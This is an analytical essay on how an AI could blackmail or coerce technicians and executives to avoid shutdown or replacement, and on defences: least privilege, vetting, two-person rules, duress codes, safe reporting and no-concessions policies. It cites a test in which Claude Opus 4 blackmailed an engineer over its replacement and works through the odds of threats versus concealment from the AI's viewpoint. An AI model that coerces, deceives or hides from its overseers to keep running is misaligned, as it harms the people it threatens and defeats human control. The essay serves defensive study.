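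To test whether the attack had changed people's minds only by revealing that China was more hostile than they had thought, Dafoe and colleagues had two other groups read about a Chinese plane making several dangerous passes near an American one. In one version the planes narrowly missed each other, and in the other they collided and the American pilot died. The Chinese pilot behaved the same way in both versions, but support for force was 46 per cent after the near miss and 58 per cent after the collision. Another group read about an American pilot who had crashed in a storm, and was no more willing to fight than people who had read only the background. A death seems to make people more willing to fight when an opponent is responsible for it, probably because backing down then looks like a loss of honour or reputation.

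It is unclear whether people would react to harm done by an AI as Dafoe's respondents did to the missile or as they did to the storm. If an AI disabled a hospital's computers and officials blamed a software fault, the public might react much as the respondents did to the storm. If the AI had first sent a list of demands, the failure would look like an attack.

The experiment is limited as evidence about threats because its scenarios involved physical attacks and dangerous flying but no verbal threats, and its participants were members of the public who would not have to make the decision. For threats, Dafoe and colleagues rely on history. In the XYZ Affair of the 1790s, French officials demanded bribes from American diplomats. The American public was furious, and many people called for a stronger military. From cases like this, Dafoe and colleagues infer that coercion provokes people more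 when it is public, explicit, insulting and deliberate, and when nobody apologises for it. This could explain why governments often make their demands privately at first.

Provoking resistance is a much bigger problem for an AI that threatens a city than for one that privately blackmails a technician. The blackmail is explicit and deliberate, but nobody is watching to see whether the technician backs down, and she might be furious or just ashamed.

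A government that made such a threat public could also find it harder to give in later. *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (Dafoe, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a study of public opinion in China, argues that leaders who draw attention to foreign provocations face more disapproval if they fail to act tough. An AI would therefore want the president to keep its phone call secret, and a president who was thinking of giving in would want the same.

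Concealment doesn't necessarily avoid this anger. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang note that President Roosevelt cited the attack on Pearl Harbor as evidence that Japan had been negotiating in bad faith while it planned for war. People who discovered that a trusted AI had been lying to them for a year might resist it at least as fiercely as people it had threatened. But the lies would have delayed their resistance, and that delay helps an AI that uses the time to become stronger.

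### Punishing the right people

In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas asked why some violence makes civilians cooperate with an armed group and some drives them to its enemies. If soldiers burn a whole village because somebody there helped the rebels, people who obeyed the soldiers lose their homes too, and joining the rebels may offer them some protection. If the soldiers punish only the people who helped the rebels, everyone else can stay safe by cooperating. In Ellsberg's terms, indiscriminate violence makes *q* and *r* nearly equal, while selective violence keeps a gap between them.

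Blackmail is highly selective, since the AI can expose the technician and leave her colleagues alone, whereas a blackout hits people who wanted to give in along with those who refused. On Kalyvas's reasoning, an AI that needed cooperation from a population would do better to threaten individuals than to cut off their electricity. Selective threats might also be easier for an AI than for a human army. Armed groups usually depend on local people to tell them who has helped the other side, and some informers lie to settle private quarrels. An AI that could read people's messages would need fewer informers.

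Kalyvas also argued that civilians tend to cooperate with whichever side controls the place where they live, because that side can protect them and punish them. By this argument, an AI in hiding would be at a disadvantage. The technician lives among police officers, courts and managers, and the AI has no territory where she could take refuge if they found out what she had done. An AI that controlled a town could demand cooperation there much more effectively. The theory is about which kinds of violence work better than others, so it doesn't compare threats with secrecy in either case.

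### Finding out in time

Some AI systems hid sabotage from their users in 2026 tests, and concealment may be getting easier. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

Discovering an AI's plan helps only if people can still respond. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute responded to the hacking test in which agents acted against real people. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, further restricted the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. By October it was able to resume most of its testing. It could do this because it controlled when the agents ran and what they could reach.

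Let *d* be the chance that people discover an AI's plan, and *a* the chance that they can still stop it once they know, so the chance that they stop it is *da*. Suppose, again only for illustration, that using threats instead of hiding raises *d* from 0.3 to 0.8. While the AI runs on one server and *a* is 0.9, its chance of being stopped rises from 27 per cent to 72 per cent. Once it has copies in many countries and *a* is 0.05, that chance rises only from 1.5 per cent to 4 per cent. Early on, therefore, threats add the most to an AI's risk of being stopped, and that is also when it most needs people's help.

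If the technician shows her manager the message on Wednesday, the company can switch off the server and look for the program set to send her old email. If she waits until the following Monday, the AI may have copied itself elsewhere, and her confession will mainly help investigators work out how it escaped.

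## Reducing the leverage over people who control AI and infrastructure

How soon the technician shows her manager the threatening message depends partly on decisions her employer made long before it arrived: how much of her email the AI could read, how much she could do without anyone else's approval, and how the company treats employees who confess. Developers can train their models not to blackmail people, but an employer can't easily check how well the training worked, so it needs protections that would still help if a model did make a threat.

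### Limiting what an agent can read

An AI that schedules calculations needs the server logs and perhaps a calendar, but not ten years of staff email. Security engineers call this the principle of least privilege, which means that each person or program gets only the access its job requires. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, covers how to prevent theft of the numbers that make up a trained model. It includes least privilege in the lowest of its five security levels. European data protection law similarly lets companies use only the personal data they need for a stated purpose and keep it no longer than necessary.

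If the company had deleted old mail after two years, the email about the stolen drives might no longer exist. Many companies have to keep records for legal reasons, but they can move them to an archive that no agent can open.

In the Claude Opus 4 test, the model had access to an engineer's secret, news of its own replacement and a way to send messages. It needed all three to blackmail the engineer. An email assistant has to read email, but a company could keep plans to replace the assistant out of that email, or have a person approve its messages to staff. Approval takes time, though, and people who approve hundreds of harmless messages a day may stop reading them.

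These limits don't stop an AI from finding secrets elsewhere, for example in data that brokers sell, or from fabricating a sexual picture, which requires no secret. An agent that is good at hacking might also break into the archive, but a monitor could recognise the break-in as an attack, whereas an agent with permission to read everyone's mail can find the technician's secret during ordinary work.

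### Vetting people for secrets

Governments also try to reduce leverage by checking people before trusting them with secrets. US officials currently assess applicants for security clearances under guidelines from 2017. They consider whether relatives, friends or property abroad could expose an applicant to pressure, under the guideline on foreign influence. An engineer whose parents live under a hostile government may fail this test without having done anything wrong. The guideline on personal conduct covers behaviour that could damage someone's standing if it became known, and attempts to conceal it. Applicants can improve their chances by correcting a false answer before anyone confronts them with it, or by taking steps to reduce their vulnerability to pressure. The technician's theft would count against her, but less so if she had already admitted it.

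For decades, the government gave gay employees the opposite incentive. In 1950 a Senate committee under Clyde Hoey concluded that they were unfit for government work, partly because foreign spies could blackmail them. Its main example was Alfred Redl, an Austrian intelligence officer who sold secrets to Russia before the First World War but may have done it mostly for money. In 1953 President Eisenhower signed an order that made "sexual perversion" a ground for dismissal. Thousands of people lost their jobs, as the historian David Johnson describes in *The Lavender Scare* (2004).

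The policy helped create the danger it was meant to prevent. In Ellsberg's terms, the threat of dismissal raised *h*, the harm that exposure would do. It also made reporting a blackmail attempt to the security office useless, because the official would lose the job anyway. Such blackmail did happen in Britain, where sex between men was a crime until 1967. In the mid-1950s Soviet agents photographed John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow, with other men and threatened to expose him. He spied for them until his arrest in 1962, though he also took their money.

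Later research found little sign of such blackmail in the United States. In a 1991 report for PERSEREC, the psychologist Theodore Sarbin looked at 117 Americans who had spied or tried to since 1945. Six had been identified as gay. None of the six had been a target of blackmail, although one claimed to have been coerced. This evidence is limited because it covers only spies who were caught, and the government had denied many gay people access to secrets. But it doesn't support the idea that gay people were an unusual risk. In 1995 President Clinton ordered agencies not to refuse security clearances solely because of sexual orientation.

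An employer that wants to protect the technician therefore has to be careful about what it punishes. It has good reason to discipline theft, but if it sacks people for having debts, an affair or a history of depression, it gives blackmailers leverage over them.

Vetting also gathers secrets in one place. Applicants for US clearances describe their finances, foreign contacts and past drug use on the SF-86 form. According to RAND, hackers based in China broke into the government's personnel office using a password or similar credential stolen from a subcontractor, in a breach that affected tens of millions of these records. An AI company that questioned its staff as thoroughly would create records that an AI could use to blackmail them, and would have to keep those records away from its own agents.

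### Splitting authority

RAND treats bribery and extortion of staff as realistic ways to steal a model. Even a minor criminal can find out where an employee lives and threaten violence. A recruiter can also ask for a small favour, such as copying a single file, and then use it as blackmail material. Ukraine says Russian agents have blackmailed teenagers this way. Recruiters can hide whom they work for and claim to represent a cause the employee supports. An AI could use any of these methods, but it would need human help to carry out violence.

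One defence is to limit what a single coerced employee can do. RAND recommends that at least two people approve any change to sensitive code, and that several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy of a model. At a higher security level, even two people acting together would need further approval to physically reach the machines, and changes to the code that controls access to the model would wait at least 24 hours so that others had time to object.

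The United States has used two-person rules for nuclear weapons since the Cold War. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally, crews in two separate centres must send the launch command. If only one centre sends it, a timer starts and any other centre in the squadron can cancel the launch. For other work on nuclear weapons, each of the two people must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

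Everyone with this kind of access belongs to the Personnel Reliability Program. Before certifying someone, an official interviews them and reviews their security investigation, medical records and personnel records. Members must then report anything that might affect their own or a colleague's reliability, and commanders can suspend them immediately. RAND recommends a similar programme for people with direct access to the most valuable AI models.

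The benefit of a two-person rule depends on how many people are eligible to approve. Suppose a threat works on any given person 15 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If an AI needs one particular engineer's approval, it has a 15 per cent chance of getting it. If it needs the approval of two particular engineers, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. If any two of three engineers can approve, the AI can threaten all three, and its chance of getting at least two approvals is 6 per cent. With ten eligible engineers, the chance rises to 46 per cent, although threatening all ten also gives more people a chance to report the AI.

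This supports keeping the group small. Some of the specialists RAND consulted thought a model could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. For its third security level, RAND suggests limits of 100 people for restricted access, 50 for direct access on an isolated network, and 20 for making copies.

Shutting an AI down, however, should take only one person, and several people should be able to do it. If two particular people must agree to switch off the technician's server, the AI has to coerce only one of them to keep it running, and its chance of success is 28 per cent. If any one of three people can switch it off, the AI has to coerce all three, and its chance falls to about 0.3 per cent. Similarly, a Minuteman launch normally takes two centres, but one centre can cancel a launch that another has started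 alone. The drawback is that a careless or angry employee could interrupt important work, which matters much more in a hospital or power station than in a data centre running a calculation that can be restarted.

A second person may also fail to act as a check on the first. In 2014 the US Air Force found that more than 90 missile officers at a base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests or had known about the cheating and not stopped it, even though their programme relied on colleagues to report one another. Even without cheating, an AI company could make the second approval worthless by letting a tired engineer approve code without understanding it, or by giving the job to another copy of the same AI.

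Splitting authority slows people down in an emergency. An engineer restoring a hospital's network at three in the morning may not be able to find a second person, and a 24-hour wait could delay an urgent repair. Companies therefore tend to allow exceptions, which attackers can exploit. RAND warns that intruders may disrupt an important service so that staff will bypass security in their hurry to fix it. An emergency procedure would be safer if it let one person act at once but immediately alerted several others.

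These rules also usually don't cover the people at the top of an organisation. Many people have to cooperate to launch an American nuclear missile, but the president alone can order it. A chief executive who can overrule the security team is a similar weak point, and company heads were among the few people Karnofsky thought an AI might threaten. RAND recommends that the security team be able to resist pressure from the company's leaders, and its highest security level adds personal protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material.

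AI companies have adopted some of these measures. In June 2024 OpenAI said that it required more than one person to approve access to the stored weights of its research models. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it was protecting Claude Opus 4 with more than 100 security controls, including two-person authorisation for access to the model's weights. However, the standard it was applying excluded attacks by employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that handle the weights. An AI would have most reason to coerce those employees. Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels to set its own security targets. These policies mainly address the theft of models by outsiders rather than a model's coercion of the staff who run it.

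Access controls don't protect everything a coerced employee could give away. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that part of the know-how behind advanced AI is in people's heads, and that an employee can pass some of it on in a brief conversation. A two-person rule, for example, can stop an engineer from copying a model alone, but not from explaining over the phone how to train a better one.

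### Making it safer to report

The technician can obey, refuse or report the threat. On the earlier figures, her average loss is 35 if she obeys and 50 if she refuses. If reporting would mean confessing to the theft and probably losing her job, her loss from reporting might be 70, so she obeys. If her employer has promised nothing worse than a reprimand to anyone who reports a threat, that loss might be only 15, and reporting becomes her best choice.

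Aviation has used a promise like this since the 1970s. American pilots who make a mistake can report it confidentially to a system run by NASA, which doesn't enforce the rules. If they report an unintentional violation within ten days, the regulator usually won't impose a penalty. The protection doesn't cover crimes, so it wouldn't help the technician. Her employer could promise not to sack her or call the police, but it couldn't stop a prosecutor from charging her.

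She would also have to believe the promise. An employer faces the same assurance problem as a blackmailer but has better ways to solve it. The employer can put the promise in a contract that a court will enforce, and other employees will see whether the employer keeps it.

People need to be able to report coercion through a channel that the AI can't monitor or block, such as a phone call or a visit to someone's office. They should also be able to report to someone above their managers, because the AI may be blackmailing a manager. RAND recommends clear instructions for reporting suspected improper access to a model, including how to report it to the FBI if a senior official is involved.

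Colleagues may notice that something is wrong even if the victim says nothing. RAND cites a Defense Department finding that in almost 40 per cent of cases where employees were convicted of taking information, people had noticed worrying or changed behaviour before the arrest. This doesn't show how useful such suspicions are, because many innocent employees also start behaving differently, for instance during a divorce. A company that investigated all of them would make its staff miserable and might teach them to hide their problems.

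Some victims can't speak freely because whoever is threatening them is watching. Alarm systems in banks often accept a duress code, which appears to work normally but silently calls for help. A data centre could have a code that appeared to approve the change the AI wanted while actually delaying it and alerting security staff. Staff would have to learn the code in person, since an AI that reads the company's mail would otherwise learn it too. The code would also help only if the response to it worked. If the two Northern Bank officials had sent a silent alarm, police would still have had to reach their families before the gang found out.

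A victim can also remove the leverage by revealing the secret first. After the *National Enquirer* reported that Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, was having an affair, the company that owned the newspaper offered not to publish intimate photographs it had obtained if he stated publicly that he had no evidence of a political motive behind its reporting. Bezos refused, and in February 2019 he published the company's emails, including their descriptions of the photographs. The company said it had acted lawfully, and prosecutors brought no charges.

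By publishing the emails, Bezos gave up much of the privacy he was trying to protect, but the threat could no longer make him do anything. He could bear this better than most people because the affair was already public, he was then the richest man in the world, and nobody could sack him over it. If the technician sent her employer the old email, she would inflict on herself the punishment the AI had threatened. Disclosure would help her only if she could choose whom to tell and on what terms, which a confidential channel with a promise of leniency would allow.

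### Rules against giving in

Employers and governments can also try to deter threats by refusing to meet demands. The longest record of such a policy comes from kidnapping. Since 1973 the United States has refused to make concessions to terrorists who hold Americans hostage. Jenkins (2018) reviewed more than four decades of evidence for RAND in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* and found little sign that the policy deters kidnappings.

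A database that Jenkins used lists 356 Americans, 149 Britons, 143 French citizens and 108 Germans kidnapped by terrorists and other groups between 1970 and 2016. The two countries with the clearest policies of refusing to pay ransom had the most victims, but this may only be because more Americans and Britons were working in dangerous places. *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, from the think tank New America, found a similar pattern from 2001 onwards, with 225 American hostages, 148 Italian, 143 French and 137 British, and no clear link between a country's policy and how many of its citizens were taken.

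Jenkins gives several reasons why refusal may not deter kidnappers. Some have never heard of the policy. Others may not believe it, since the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to free hostages in Lebanon. Many don't care, because they expect a family or company to pay, or because they want publicity or a human shield. In Argentina, guerrillas switched from kidnapping officials to kidnapping company executives, seemingly because the government took a hard line, and their ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

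Paying may still encourage more kidnappings. Brandt, George and Sandler, in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, compared groups of countries that differed in how often they gave in. They found that terrorists' successes in negotiations between 2001 and 2013 encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. This is compatible with Jenkins's doubts about refusing to pay, because a reward can attract more kidnappers even if one government's refusal is too unclear, or too easy to get round, to deter them. Jenkins also thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusing prevents it.

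When governments refuse to pay ransoms, much of the harm falls on the people already held hostage. According to New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die*, jihadist groups freed eight in ten hostages from the European Union, but only one in three Britons and one in four Americans. These groups were also especially hostile to the United States and Britain, so those countries' refusal to pay can't explain the whole difference.

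In March 1991, after more than two decades of kidnappings by organised criminals, Italy's parliament passed a law that froze the assets of victims and their close relatives to stop families from paying ransoms. Kidnapping for ransom then almost disappeared, but it had been declining for years. In *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, Barbieri and Mete (2021) counted an average of 46 cases a year between 1974 and 1984, and about ten a year over the following decade. They conclude that the law was "not a watershed moment" and give more weight to political pressure, better-organised police and harsher treatment of kidnappers. They also think that ransoms were probably still paid after 1991, perhaps with secret state funds.

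Magistrates could already freeze a family's money before 1991, and one did so after Cesare Casella was kidnapped in January 1988. His family had paid one billion lire that August, but the kidnappers called it a first instalment and demanded more. Casella spent 743 days in captivity before he freed himself. Families in this position often felt that the state had betrayed them and looked for other ways to pay, which gave them a reason to hide things from investigators. Vannini, Detotto and McCannon, however, argue in *Ransom Kidnapping* (2019) that limiting a family's ability to pay makes kidnapping less frequent, though they warn that it may affect how long victims are held and how many die.

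Britain plans to try a similar idea against ransomware. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), published on 3 December, announced a ban on ransom payments by operators of critical infrastructure and by public bodies such as hospitals, schools and councils. Medium and large businesses could still pay but would have to report attacks. The measures are not yet law, but the government intends to include them in its National Security Bill.

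The plan is weaker than earlier versions. *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026) explains that the government once intended to require victims not covered by the ban to give notice before paying, so that officials could block illegal payments. Under the new plan, companies would report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it and again after 28 days, and would disclose a payment only after making it. The government also won't publish a full list of the infrastructure operators covered by the ban. Criminals who can't tell whether a victim is allowed to pay have less reason to avoid that victim, and many choose their victims opportunistically anyway.

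There is no evidence yet on whether the ban will deter attackers. If it doesn't, a hospital whose files are locked will have lost the option of paying to unlock them while its patients wait. Synnovis refused to pay in 2024 and took months to rebuild its systems, so a ban without good backups could lead to long disruptions. The government has promised £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses with cyber security, but hospitals will need to be able to restore their systems without the attackers' decryption key.

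Rules like these might deter a hidden AI better than they deter kidnappers, since it has more to lose from a refusal. But a ban on payments wouldn't cover a demand that the technician leave a server on. If her employer forbade staff to obey any threat and sacked those who did, it would repeat the mistake of the 1950s, because after her first favour the AI could also threaten to expose that and get her sacked.

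The company could instead announce that it will never postpone an AI's replacement or restore its access because of a threat, and that it will protect employees who report a threat, even if they have already obeyed it. Employees would have less reason to report early if late confessions earned full protection, so the company might offer the most generous terms for the first two days. The technician would then have a reason to go to her manager on Wednesday, while somebody could still switch off the server.
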